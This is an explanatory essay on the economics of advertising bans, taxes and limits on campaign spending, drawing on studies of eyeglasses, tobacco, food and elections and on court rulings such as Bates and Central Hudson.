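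Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that even advertisements that contain no facts can be informative. Suppose a company spends 3 on advertising for each new buyer of its soap and earns 1 on each bar. If the soap is good, the buyer comes back for nine more bars and the company makes a profit of 7. If the soap is bad, the buyer never returns and the company loses 2. So people who try advertised soaps will tend to find good ones, whether or not they know why.

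The argument fails if bad soap is so cheap to make that one sale earns 4, because advertising it then pays too. Caves and Greene compared advertising with quality rankings in 196 product categories and found that the two were generally unrelated, though they did go together for innovative goods and for goods where buyers rely on both inspection and experience. The argument also gives little support to heavy advertising by brands that most shoppers have already tried.

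Even if advertising informs buyers, firms may advertise too much or too little, but in a model Gerard Butters published in 1977, they advertise exactly the right amount. Firms sell identical goods, all buyers value them equally, and a buyer can buy only from a firm whose advertisement has arrived. The firm with the highest price sells only to buyers who have received no other advertisement, so it takes no customers from rivals. Its price equals the product's full value to the buyer, so its gain from the sale is the whole gain to society. Firms with lower prices take some customers from rivals, which encourages too much advertising, and leave other buyers with a bargain, which encourages too little. In this model, the two effects cancel out.

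Small changes to the model overturn that result. If some buyers value the product more than others, firms advertise too little. Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro found in 1984 that a few firms selling different versions of a product advertise too much. Creane and Manduchi note in *Informative Advertising in Monopolistically Competitive Markets* (2019) that this analysis assumes every consumer receives at least one advertisement. In that case, extra advertising mostly changes who sells to whom, as in the two-firm table. In a related paper, Creane modeled a continuum of tiny firms and found that they advertise too little even if advertising reaches everyone. Overall, too much advertising seems most likely where a few firms compete for buyers who already know them all.

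Bagwell sets out a simpler version of Grossman and Shapiro's model, with two firms whose products suit different tastes. Buyers can buy only from a firm whose advertisement reaches them. The table shows what happens in a market of 100 buyers when the cost of advertising doubles.

| | Cheaper advertising | Costlier advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers each firm reaches | 83 | 67 |
| Buyers neither firm reaches | 3 | 11 |
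| Margin on each sale | 14.1 | 20 |
| Each firm's profit after advertising | 343 | 444 |

(In Bagwell's notation, *t* is 10 and *a* rises from 10 to 20.)

Both firms earn more, even though each spends more on advertising and reaches fewer people. Fewer buyers can compare the two products, so each firm can charge more. In the contest model, where prices are fixed, a tax on advertising left profits unchanged. In this model, firms would welcome the tax even if the state kept the money, and customers would pay for the higher profits through higher prices.

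### The price of eyeglasses

American states once provided a natural test of this. By 1963 about three quarters of them restricted eyeglass advertising in some way, usually at the urging of the profession. Arkansas's law covered window displays, handbills and posters.

Benham (1972), in *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses*, used a national survey of what people paid for eyeglasses in 1963. In states that did not restrict eyeglass advertising, 127 buyers paid an average of $26.34. In states that banned it completely, 50 buyers paid an average of $33.04, about 25% more. The gap was similar after he adjusted for income, age, sex and family size. At the extremes, prices in North Carolina were more than double those in Texas and the District of Columbia. But that comparison covers only 48 people, and North Carolina had other laws that probably raised prices.

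The advertising cost much less than buyers saved, though only one large firm told Benham what it spent, about $2 a pair. The savings probably came from cheap, high-volume chains, which need customers from a wide area. Clinics and commercial firms sold to 36% of buyers in states that allowed advertising and 15% where it was illegal. Several chains told Benham they would not enter a market where they couldn't advertise.

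Other restrictions on competition, or residents buying better glasses, could explain the higher prices in states that ban advertising. Benham tested both explanations. Allowing for the number of opticians and optometrists per person left his result essentially unchanged. In 1971 he priced the same frames and lenses at nineteen outlets and found an average of $25.90 in Texas, where advertising was unrestricted, and $31.70 in New Mexico, where it was restricted. These checks help, but Benham acknowledged that he could not rule out the effects of other regulations.

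Later studies followed prices as advertising stopped or started, which is a stronger test. During a newspaper strike in 1978, the prices of some commonly advertised groceries rose in Queens compared with Long Island, and returned to normal when the strike ended. After the Supreme Court overturned Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices in 1996, stores that advertised cut the prices of their advertised products substantially. The prices of other products hardly changed, so the benefit was narrower than Benham's results might suggest.

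Established sellers had good reason to like the bans, because total spending per person on glasses and eye tests was higher where advertising was illegal. A ban also saves them the cost of advertising and reduces price competition. An optometrist in the District of Columbia told Benham that restrictions would be the first item on the agenda if the profession ever gained control there.

These findings apply best to shops and services. Boyer found in 1974 that heavy advertising went with high profits among manufacturers of consumer goods, but with slightly lower profits in retailing and services. He thought retailers' advertising was more informative. *Information content of advertising* reports that advertisements for larger brands give less information, and that advertisements comparing a product with a rival's give more. So buyers would probably lose less if two famous cola brands agreed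 to stop advertising than if two opticians did.

The contrast is not exact, however. Benham looked through a week of 1963 newspapers from Illinois, which allowed eyeglass advertising, and found that few of the eyeglass advertisements mentioned prices. When toy makers began advertising heavily on television in the late 1950s, stores' margins on toys fell substantially, perhaps because shoppers could easily compare what different stores charged for a well-known toy.

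### The lawyers' ban

American lawyers, like Pigou's barristers, had a rule against advertising. A dispute over the rule led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977).

John Bates and Van O'Steen had opened a "legal clinic" in Phoenix that handled only routine cases, such as uncontested divorces and name changes. They kept fees low by using standard forms and serving many clients. After two years they decided the clinic couldn't survive without advertising. In February 1976 they listed their fees in a newspaper, including $175 plus court costs for an uncontested divorce. The state bar's own low-cost program charged $250. The bar's president filed a complaint, and a committee recommended suspending both lawyers for at least six months. The Arizona Supreme Court reduced the penalty to a censure.

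One of the bar's defenses of the rule was that advertising would raise lawyers' costs, and therefore their fees. This is the waste argument from the two-firm table, except that clients pay for the waste. The Supreme Court answered that the ban made it harder for clients to find the cheapest acceptable lawyer, and so gave lawyers less reason to keep their fees low. It cited Benham's study, but admitted that nobody had yet shown how advertising affected the price of services. The Court added that the ban protected established lawyers, because newcomers need years to build the contacts that bring in clients. It ruled, by five votes to four, that states could not stop lawyers from truthfully advertising the price of routine services.

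Bates and O'Steen also argued that the rule violated the Sherman Act, but they lost this point unanimously. Two years earlier, the Court had treated a Virginia bar association's schedule of minimum fees as "a classic example of price fixing". The Arizona rule was exempt because the state's highest court had imposed it, and the Sherman Act doesn't cover a state acting as sovereign. State enforcement therefore gave the lawyers legal protection that private agreements not to advertise lack, and clients who lost from the rule couldn't use the Sherman Act to challenge it.

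Kobayashi and Muris, in *I Can See Clearly Now*, write that court rulings and pressure from the antitrust agencies have removed most barriers to truthful advertising by professionals, and that prices fell as a result. Muris is not neutral, since he chaired the FTC from 2001 to 2004, but the claim agrees with most of the studies Bagwell surveys.

The *Bates* ruling still allowed states to act against false or misleading claims. The Court also said that broadcasting raised special problems, and cited the case that had upheld the ban on cigarette commercials.

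### Viewers and passers-by

Advertising also pays for newspapers, broadcasting and websites. If a firm spends 20 on a campaign and 8 of that pays for programs that viewers value at 8, at most 12 is wasted. In the two-firm table, a ban would then save the firms 40, but viewers could lose programs worth up to 16 to them. The loss would be smaller if other advertisers bought the empty airtime, even at a lower price.

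Becker and Murphy treat programs as what viewers receive for putting up with commercials. People who stay tuned presumably find the programs worth the annoyance. But this reasoning doesn't cover people who can't avoid an advertisement and get nothing in return for seeing it. Bagwell gives the example of an offensive advertisement on a passing bus, and compares such advertising to pollution. An advertiser that ignores the harm it does to its rivals will ignore this harm too, so an agreement among advertisers to cut back could make the street more pleasant as well as save them money.

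### Health against profit

When a product is harmful, an advertising ban may most benefit the people who would otherwise have bought it without thinking of the harm. Campaigners sometimes argue both that companies waste money on advertising that cancels out their rivals' and that this advertising leads more people to smoke, drink or gamble. But the more the advertising cancels out, the less it can increase the number of people who do these things.

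The two firms in the earlier example spend 40 between them on advertising and would earn 100 if neither advertised. If their advertising also brings in extra sales, a ban saves them 40 but costs them the margin on those sales.

| Margin on extra sales | Firms' gain from a ban | Fall in sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 10 | 30 | 9% |
| 20 | 20 | 17% |
| 40 | 0 | 29% |
| 60 | −20 | 38% |

In the top row, the firms get the full benefit and health doesn't improve. In the bottom row, health improves most and the firms lose money. In the rows between, both the firms and health benefit, but each unit of margin from extra sales reduces the firms' gain by one unit. So one ban can seldom deliver both benefits in full.

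A company that says its advertising only moves customers between brands implies that a ban on all such advertising would save the industry money without reducing total sales. The company could still have an honest reason to object, for example if it advertises better than its rivals or is new to the market. Opposition from the whole industry would be better evidence that advertising increases total sales, though firms may also fear that one restriction will lead to others.

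Price changes can reduce the trade-off. Suppose a ban weakens price competition, as it seems to have done for eyeglasses, and the price of a pack rises from 2 to 2.20. If a 10% price rise reduces sales by 4%, the estimate that Bulow and Klemperer used for cigarettes, the companies sell 96 packs instead of 100. If each pack costs 1 to supply, their total margin rises from 100 to about 115. Profits rise and smoking falls, but the remaining smokers pay more per pack. If a ban weakened brand loyalty instead, prices might fall and people might smoke more. The studies of the 1971 ban support both possibilities.

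A small effect on sales can matter more than a large saving on advertising. Suppose that each sale that earns a company a margin of 1 does 5 of harm to the buyer and other people. If advertising adds only 10 to the companies' total margin, banning it prevents 50 of harm and leaves the companies 30 better off. Companies that sell a harmful product would keep most of the money saved on advertising, but the public would gain more than they would.

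## What have other advertising bans and taxes done?

The American ban on cigarette commercials did not cover other media, and within five years the cigarette companies were spending as much on advertising as before. Other governments have banned advertising in more media or restricted it for other products, mostly for health reasons. Firms have usually opposed these restrictions.

### Partial and complete tobacco bans

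Britain took cigarette commercials off the air in 1965. Norway and Finland went further and banned all tobacco advertising, in 1975 and 1977.

Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, estimated from international data that a comprehensive set of advertising bans reduces tobacco consumption by 6.3%, while a limited set has little or no effect. If a 10% price rise reduces cigarette sales by 4%, as Bulow and Klemperer assumed, a comprehensive set does about as much as a 16% price rise. Saffer and Chaloupka expected little from the outdoor advertising ban in the 1998 American settlement, but thought the $1.5 billion that the companies would pay for public education might cut tobacco use by about 2%.

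*Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy* (Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 24 studies that followed consumption over time. Eighteen found that a ban lowered consumption, but the fall was statistically significant in only ten. Two studies of 22 rich countries agreed with Saffer and Chaloupka about partial and complete bans. A study of Finland estimated that consumption was 7% lower than it would have been without the ban, but Finland introduced other tobacco rules at the same time.

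If bans did nothing, rises and falls should be about equally common, so 18 falls out of 24 is some evidence that bans reduce smoking. The evidence is weaker than it looks because 15 of the studies examined the same American broadcast ban. Nearly all of those 15 also held the companies' advertising spending constant, so their estimates leave out any effect the ban had by changing that spending, which is one of the main ways a ban could work. On the other hand, countries may ban advertising when smoking is already going out of fashion, which would make bans look more effective than they are.

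### Where the money goes

A partial ban does little if companies can buy the same attention elsewhere at a slightly higher price. Suppose a company earns extra margin of 10√E from buying E units of exposure. A unit costs 1 on television, 1.2 on posters and 5 in shops, and the company buys the cheapest kind allowed.

| Media still open | Exposure bought | Advertising spending | Extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|
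| All | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Posters and shops | 17.4 | 20.8 | 41.7 |
| Shops only | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Banning television advertising costs the company a sixth of the extra margin. Banning posters as well costs it four fifths, although posters looked unimportant while television advertising was allowed.

Companies can also put the money into price cuts, as the American cigarette companies did. That can defeat a health measure, because discounts encourage people to buy more. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 restricts free samples and large promotional discounts, and the government intends to ban advertising and sponsorship for vapes and other nicotine products from 1 June 2027.

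So far, advertising has increased as the ban has approached. Business Quarter's *Nicotine advertising expenditure rises ahead of ban* (2026) cites a forecast that British spending on nicotine advertising will reach £8 million in 2026, almost double the 2025 figure, after falling every year since 2023. Competition for new nicotine customers may explain some of the increase, but companies also have a reason to advertise before the ban because the goodwill they build can outlast it.

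The two firms each spend 25 a year to maintain goodwill of 50, half of which fades every year. Once a ban stops their advertising, both firms' goodwill shrinks at the same rate, so their market shares stay where the last campaigns left them. This makes advertising in the last year before the ban worth more than usual. If the firms look two years past the start of the ban, each spends 50 in that last year instead of 25. They still split the market evenly, so neither gains from the extra spending.

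### What firms do with their prices

Firms that can't advertise may also change their prices. Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2014), in *The Effects of Banning Advertising on Demand, Supply and Welfare*, simulated a ban on advertising crisps (potato chips) in Britain. They used records of a sample of people's purchases, both to take home and to eat on the go, and of each brand's advertising spending. Their model let a brand's advertising either help or hurt its rivals.

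Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2018) found that advertising raised total demand for crisps and made buyers less willing to pay for healthier ones. A ban would therefore reduce demand and move some buyers to healthier crisps. However, advertising had led the companies to compete less on price, so under a ban they would cut their prices and win back some of the lost sales, though not all.

Whether buyers would be better off depends on one's view of advertising. If buyers value it as part of the product, they lose more from its disappearance than they gain from lower prices. If it distorts their choices, they gain from both its disappearance and the lower prices.

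Motta (2011), in *Advertising bans*, argues that a ban can raise consumption if it leads firms to cut prices and the lower prices add more demand than the loss of advertising removes. He separates advertising's expansion effect, the extra demand it creates at given prices, from its price effect, the change in demand when it leads firms to charge more or less. Advertising that lowers prices, as eyeglass advertising did, raises consumption through both effects, so a ban reduces consumption. Advertising that builds brand images tends to raise prices, so the two effects work against each other.

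In Motta's main example, advertising by two firms makes their products seem more distinct. The table shows how a ban changes the outcome in four markets, calculated from his formulas.

| Market | Price | Units sold | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar products, no expansion effect | −40% | +28% | −17% |
| Similar products, strong expansion effect | −35% | +1% | −30% |
| Very different products, no expansion effect | −2% | +1% | +0.3% |
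| Very different products, strong expansion effect | −1% | −0.5% | −1% |

(In his notation, *a* is 10, *ḡ* is 2 and *k* is 1. *b̄* is 3 for similar products and 10 for very different ones, and *l* is 2 with no expansion effect and 0 with a strong one.)

The top row assumes fixed demand, as in the standard example, yet the firms lose from a ban because advertising had kept them from undercutting each other. They gain only in the third row, and only slightly. Motta quotes a Philip Morris manager who feared that without image advertising "price will become the main factor in seizing market share". Motta thinks cigarettes and colas are close to the top row, since people in blind tests usually can't pick out their favorite brand.

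If Saffer and Chaloupka are right that complete tobacco bans reduce consumption, those bans have not had the effect in the top row. The result also depends on the assumption that advertising makes brands seem more distinct. In one example in Motta's *Advertising bans* (1997), an earlier version of the paper, advertising makes people willing to pay more for a brand without making it seem more distinct from its rival. A ban then never raises consumption and can benefit both firms.

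The earlier version also contrasts the American cigarette companies, which did not oppose the broadcast ban, with European producers, which lobbied hard against a ban. Motta suggests the Europeans either relied on advertising to keep prices up or thought it still enlarged their market. The scope of the proposal may also have mattered, because a company that can move to magazines and billboards has less reason to fear a price war than one that loses all its advertising.

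### Britain's rules on less healthy food

Since 5 January 2026, Britain has restricted advertising for food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar. Companies cannot advertise identifiable products of this kind on television between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., or in paid online adverts at any time, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2026). The rules cover products in 13 categories, including crisps, confectionery and ready meals, that are classed as less healthy based on a nutrition score.

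*Mind the gaps*, a report by Bone, Beloe and colleagues for the research foundation Nesta, describes the advertising that the rules still allow. Advertisers can use posters, company websites and apps. Small and medium-sized businesses are exempt, and larger ones can still advertise a brand, or a range such as Cadbury's Dairy Milk, as long as no identifiable less healthy product appears.

The British government's 2021 analysis predicted that 81% of the spending removed from television and the internet would move to other media. Posters and other outdoor advertising would get the largest share, 26%. Bone and colleagues estimate that the rules affect 8% of all food and drink advertising spending, or about 1% after accounting for these moves and the switch to brand advertising. Closing the gaps would raise the affected share to as much as 33%.

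The first evidence suggests a large shift in television advertising. Ebiquity's *LHF advertising after the watershed* compares the last three months of 2025, when companies were already following the rules voluntarily, with the same months of 2024. Advertising on traditional television fell by 61% for confectionery and snacks and 72% for frozen food, but only 7% overall. Some soft drink companies advertised their sugar-free versions during the day and the sugary ones after 9 p.m. One chocolate company ran a daytime commercial that showed no chocolate.

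The advertisements have changed as well. The advertising technology company XR found identifiable less healthy food in 23% of the British Christmas advertisements it examined from 2024 and in 2% of those from 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Advertising restrictions reshape British Christmas campaigns* (2026). The 2026 sample had only 54 advertisements, so 2% is one advertisement. Advanced Television's *HFSS restrictions hit short-term sales potential* (2026) reports that in the affected categories, scores on System1's test of how well advertisements are likely to sell in the short term fell by 8.3%, while scores for long-term brand building hardly changed.

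These figures do not show whether people are eating less of the restricted food. A research team plans to study this using the weekly purchases of about 30,000 households between 2024 and 2026, according to ISRCTN's *A multicomponent evaluation of new restrictions on marketing of less healthy foods*. Until then, the best evidence comes from simulations. In the simulated ban on advertising sugary cola, many people switched to other sugary drinks.

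The rules probably favor companies with famous names and wide ranges, which can advertise without showing a restricted product, although the exemption for smaller businesses helps their smaller competitors. Broadcasters have the most to lose, and their losses may grow if the government applies its new, stricter nutrition score to advertising, which it has not yet done. The Obesity Health Alliance, a campaign group, checked the commercials during one popular television final and estimated in *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026) that six of the seven identifiable products that passed the current score would fail the new one. A study by Oxford Economics found that wider rules could affect up to £1 billion of advertising a year, according to *Ограничения на рекламу еды в Великобритании могут затронуть £1 млрд рекламных расходов* (2026), the Russian trade publication Sostav's summary of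 a *Financial Times* report. Most of that money would move to other media or products, but £80 million to £100 million would leave Britain.

The advertising rules have also changed the food, an effect the two-firm table does not include. Sostav reports that companies have spent hundreds of millions changing recipes so that their products pass the current score.

### Newcomers

An advertising ban affects brands differently depending on how well people already know them. Quebec prohibits advertising directed at children, while other Canadian provinces allow it. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* compares the market shares of children's cereals in Quebec and the other provinces. Older, better-known brands had larger shares in Quebec, and newer brands had smaller ones. This fits the idea that advertising makes people aware of a brand, which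 helps new brands most. Families in Quebec may also have different tastes, but those would produce the same pattern only if they favored older brands over newer ones.

Doraszelski and Markovich reach a similar conclusion about advertising that builds goodwill. Restricting it makes buyers more expensive to reach, and in their model expensive advertising leaves one firm dominant. They note that concentration rose after governments regulated cigarette and beer advertising. But established firms in the model also sometimes advertise heavily to keep newcomers out, and a ban prevents this.

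How long a ban protects established firms depends on how quickly people forget their brands. Suppose two firms each have goodwill of 50 when a ban begins, half of it fades every year, and being visible on the shelf is worth 5 to every brand. A newcomer with no goodwill gets 4% of the market in the first year, 8% in the second, 13% in the third and 18% in the fourth, and its share eventually approaches a third. If the state also hides the products from view, as many countries do with cigarettes, the newcomer gets nothing.

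A ban can even improve health by keeping new companies out. Tan (2006), in *The Effects of Taxes and Advertising Restrictions on the Market Structure*, simulated the American cigarette industry and found that advertising restrictions and higher taxes both reduced smoking in the long run. Taxes did so directly, while advertising restrictions worked mainly by making the market more concentrated and had much less effect in the short run. If this is right, the same change may benefit both public health and the surviving companies, while firms that would have entered the market lose out.

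### Capture or shared escape?

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually seek regulation and that it mostly serves their interests. The state can give firms benefits they find hard to arrange on their own, such as barriers to newcomers and support for high prices. Economists call it capture when an industry controls its own regulation.

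An advertising ban could help firms escape a prisoner's dilemma, in which case they gain because they stop wasting money. It could also be a case of regulatory capture, in which firms gain at the expense of customers or would-be rivals. Firms would welcome either kind of ban, so the industry's support doesn't show which kind it is.

Suppose a ban raises the joint profits of two firms by 40. If their advertising bills fell by 40 and prices stayed the same, they escaped a dilemma. If their advertising bills fell by 10 and they earned the other 30 by charging more, three quarters of the gain came from customers. Other evidence can help to separate the two explanations:

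| Evidence | Shared escape | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Source of extra profit | Smaller advertising bills | Higher prices, or sales that newcomers would have won |
| New brands | More of them, since profits are higher | Fewer of them, or none that grow |
| What the firms ask for | A limit that binds every firm | A limit that weighs most on newcomers |

The American cigarette advertising ban shows signs of both an escape from the arms race and regulatory capture. The companies saved money at first, which suggests an escape, but they later spent as much as before while newcomers stayed out, which suggests capture. In Quebec, the old cereal brands gained at the expense of new ones, but that doesn't show that they asked for the law. They may have benefited by accident from a rule meant to protect children.

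Food companies in Britain clearly had influence. Bone and colleagues count eight consultations and four delays between 2018, when the government first proposed the rules, and 2026. They also cite a finding that between 2010 and 2023 ministers met food businesses and their trade associations about 40 times as often as food charities and public-interest groups. The companies used this influence to keep advertising, and won the exemption for brands. That fits Stigler's view that industries shape their own regulation, but firms caught in a prisoner's dilemma would have asked for a stricter rule.

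### Maryland's tax on digital advertising

In 2021 Maryland became the first American state to tax digital advertising specifically. The tax falls on companies that sell the advertising, such as Google, not on the firms that buy it. It applies only to companies with worldwide revenue of at least $100 million a year, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The rate starts at 2.5% of their revenue from digital advertising in Maryland and rises with worldwide revenue to 10%.

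Lawmakers wanted the tax mainly to raise money for schools, about $250 million a year, but it could also affect an advertising race. If a platform passed on the full 10%, it would charge about $111 for advertising that used to cost $100, and an advertiser with a fixed budget would buy 10% less. In the contest model, rivals whose campaigns all become more expensive keep the same market shares and profits. But advertisers could move to newspapers, billboards or smaller websites, which the tax does not cover.

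That gap was also one reason the Maryland Tax Court struck down the tax on 14 August 2026 and ordered refunds for Apple, Google and Peacock TV, according to AP's *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026). A federal law, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, forbids states to tax online commerce if they don't tax similar services offline, and the judges saw little difference between digital advertisements and those in print or on billboards. They also objected that the tax depended on worldwide revenue instead of advertising within the state. In one of the three cases, they found that an exemption for broadcasters and news media violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, according to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026).

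Maryland had collected about $535.5 million by the end of July 2026 and kept it unspent while the lawsuits continued, according to Avalara (2026), a tax software company. The state's comptroller, Brooke Lierman, said her office would keep defending the law, and Avalara expected an appeal.

The ruling matters outside Maryland because Illinois, Utah and Washington have passed similar laws within the past year. Utah and Washington already face lawsuits, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland digital ad tax rulings shift debate to what comes next* (2026). Illinois plans to charge 10% from 1 January 2027, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Maryland digital advertising tax struck down*. A tax on all advertising would meet the objection about treating online and offline services differently and leave advertisers fewer untaxed alternatives.

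### The protection of commercial speech

The First Amendment also limits what American governments can ban. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has held that it protects commercial speech, which includes advertising, though less strongly than political speech. Under the Court's main test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), a government that restricts truthful advertising for a legal product must have a substantial interest in doing so. The restriction must directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary.

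In that case, to save energy, New York had banned an electric utility from promoting the use of electricity. The Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest. It also accepted that the advertising raised demand, reasoning that the company would hardly have fought the ban otherwise. But the Court found the ban too broad because it also covered advertisements for devices that might save energy.

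The test fits the prisoner's dilemma badly. A government that banned advertising to save firms money would have to persuade a court that their profits were a substantial public interest. If it cited health instead, it would have to show that the ban reduced consumption, which is hard if rival campaigns cancel each other out. A company's opposition to a ban is also weaker evidence that advertising raises consumption than it was for the utility, because a firm with several rivals may only be trying to protect its market share.

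The federal ban on cigarette commercials survived a challenge in the early 1970s, before the Supreme Court had developed this test, partly because the government has more power over broadcasting than over other media. States have had more trouble restricting advertising in other media. In *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), the Court struck down Massachusetts rules against outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The rules on cigars and smokeless tobacco violated the First Amendment because they covered too much of the state's cities, and the rules on cigarettes conflicted with federal law.

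The First Amendment also protects what companies say about a tax. Maryland had forbidden companies to list its advertising tax as a separate charge on customers' bills. In August 2025, a federal appeals court unanimously struck down that rule because it restricted how companies communicate about prices, according to Conduit Street's *Fourth Circuit Strikes Down “Pass-Through” Ban in Maryland’s Digital Ad Tax* (2025).

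Companies can, however, give up advertising by contract. In the 1998 settlement, three years before the Court ruled against Massachusetts, the major cigarette companies agreed to stop most outdoor advertising. Such an agreement avoids much of the constitutional difficulty, but its advertising limits bind only the companies that signed.

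## Do election campaigns face the same trap?

Elections fit the assumption of fixed demand better than the detergent market does, because a constituency has one seat however much its candidates spend. If advertising wins the seat for one candidate, the others lose it. Advertising may still help the public if it raises turnout or tells voters something they did not know, but the number of seats stays the same.

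Economists also use the contest model for elections. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017), a study of Brazilian mayoral races, models a candidate's share of the votes as their share of total campaign spending, with each candidate's spending weighted by how well it wins votes. In the model, candidates want votes but dislike the work of raising money.

The cost of the race falls on different people than it does in business. A firm keeps what it does not spend on advertising, but Brazilian candidates cannot save donations for a later campaign, and they spend 99% of what they receive. A truce would leave most of the money with donors. It would spare candidates fundraising time, any personal money they put into the campaign, and perhaps some obligations to donors. For a candidate who raises money easily and cares only about winning, the race is hardly a dilemma, even if it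 wastes other people's money.

### What political commercials do to votes

*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) measured the effect of commercials in the American presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. It used the borders of television markets, as Shapiro did for antidepressants. Campaigns buy airtime for a whole market, and the counties along a market's edge hold only about 5% of its people, so they hardly influence how much a campaign buys.

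Fayette and Shelby, for example, are neighboring rural counties in Illinois, each with about 22,000 people. Fayette belongs to the St. Louis market, which also serves Missouri, where the 2008 race was close. In the 60 days before that election, St. Louis stations aired thousands of presidential commercials, while those in Shelby's market aired fewer than twenty.

Campaign advertising seems to have little effect on turnout. In a simple comparison of counties, turnout is 0.21 percentage points higher for every ten extra commercials the average adult saw, but the difference nearly vanishes between neighboring counties like Fayette and Shelby. Campaigns apparently advertise most where people were going to vote anyway.

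Commercials did affect which candidate got those votes. When the average adult saw about 22 more commercials for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin in vote share improved by about half a percentage point.

To explain how vote shares could change when turnout did not, Spenkuch and Toniatti examined the voting records of people who lived close to market borders. Registered Democrats voted less often than registered Republicans on both sides, but the gap was almost two points smaller on the side with about twenty more Democratic commercials. The commercials seem to have brought out some of one party's supporters and kept some of the other's at home, leaving total turnout unchanged.

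Campaign advertising is close to purely combative. In the last 60 days of the 2008 campaign, the average adult saw about 45 commercials for Barack Obama and almost 30 for John McCain. If both sides' commercials worked equally well, about 30 on each side canceled out, or four fifths of the total. Spenkuch and Toniatti calculate that cutting Obama's advertising to McCain's level would have reduced his lead by more than half a million votes without changing the result. They also estimate that a Democratic commercial changed two or three times as many votes as a Republican one, which would mean the canceling was not exact.

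*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) extended the border comparison to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, and also compared all counties over time. The table combines its two sets of estimates with the number of commercials that aired in the average county in the last two months of a campaign.

| Office | Vote share gained from airing 100 more commercials than the rival | Democratic commercials | Republican commercials |
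|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 points | 1,579 | 1,171 |
| Senate | 0.04–0.06 points | 1,758 | 1,637 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 points | 1,779 | 1,788 |
| House | 0.08–0.09 points | 449 | 375 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 points | 305 | 296 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 points | 88 | 79 |

Suppose two candidates for governor each plan 1,800 commercials. If only one cancels, that candidate loses 1 to 1.6 points of the vote, enough to decide a close race. If both cancel, the vote doesn't change. Sides and colleagues also conclude that candidates have little reason to stop advertising while their opponent stays on the air.

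The averages are nearly equal, but in particular places one side often airs over a thousand more commercials than the other. The study measures only the difference between the two sides, so it assumes that equal numbers cancel out. The best support for that assumption comes from Spenkuch and Toniatti, who estimated each side's effect separately. They found that a candidate's own commercials tended to raise support and the rival's to lower it, although some of the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive.

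Unlike Spenkuch and Toniatti, Sides and colleagues find that commercials work mostly by changing voters' minds. The effect is larger in races for lower offices, where voters know little about the candidates. In those races, more advertising is also associated with greater knowledge of the candidates. An agreement to limit advertising might therefore harm voters more if it were between two candidates for state treasurer than between two presidential nominees, much as one between opticians harms buyers more than one between famous cola brands.

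Online advertising may work differently. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Removing both parties' advertisements together, as a truce would, had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

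That does not show the spending was wasted. Allcott and colleagues found that users saw mostly their own party's advertisements, and that 46% of the presidential ones asked for donations while 26% tried to persuade. A campaign can thus advertise to raise money for more advertising. The results are compatible with each extra dollar spent raising anything from nothing to more than $2 in donations.

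### Who is allowed to cap spending

Many countries deal with the race by limiting campaign spending. Britain has done so since the Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act of 1883, and Canada has for decades. In Britain's 2005 general election, a party could spend about $42,000 nationally for each constituency it contested. Avis and colleagues cite a count in which two thirds of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, limited spending by parties or candidates.

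The United States is the main exception. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on donations to a candidate but struck down limits on a candidate's spending. It reasoned that campaign spending pays for speech, and that the First Amendment does not let the government decide that people are spending too much on political speech. This rules out the prisoner's dilemma argument for spending limits, which is that the rivals together spend too much.

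The Court did allow Congress to offer candidates public money in return for accepting a spending limit. Both major presidential nominees took that offer in every general election from 1976 to 2004. In 2008 McCain took it, but Obama declined and outspent him, and no major nominee has accepted it since. A voluntary limit is weak in the same way as any promise in this game, because a candidate who can raise more than the limit gains by refusing it.

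Arizona tried giving extra public money to candidates with less funding. This discouraged candidates from outspending a rival, because the rival would then receive more money. In effect, the state carried out the retaliation that sustains a truce in a repeated game. According to OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026), the Court struck down that scheme too, on the grounds that it burdened the right to spend on elections.

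In the latest ruling, *NRSC v. FEC*, on 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down federal limits on what a political party could spend in coordination with its own candidates, overruling its 2001 decision that had upheld them. CBS News put the 2024 limits at up to $3.7 million for a Senate candidate and $123,600 for a House candidate.

The Federal Election Commission, which administers the law, explains the Court's reasoning in *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The Court now allows restrictions on campaign money only to prevent the exchange of contributions for official acts or the appearance of it. Disclosure rules and limits on contributions to candidates remain. But candidates, parties and outside groups may all spend without limit, so two American candidates who both wanted a binding cap could not get one from the state.

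Republican committees brought the case, and lawyers for the Democratic Party intervened to defend the limits, arguing that they prevented corruption. Two equal rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would both have wanted to keep the limits. The split looks more like a contest between unequal rivals, in which the stronger one opposes a truce, though the parties may simply have disagreed about free speech.

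### Restraint or protection?

Cigarette companies had to ask Congress for an advertising ban, but legislators vote on the rules for their own elections, so they have no separate regulator to capture. All of them have also won at least once under the existing rules. A spending cap could therefore be an agreement among legislators tired of raising money, or a way for incumbents to hold off challengers.

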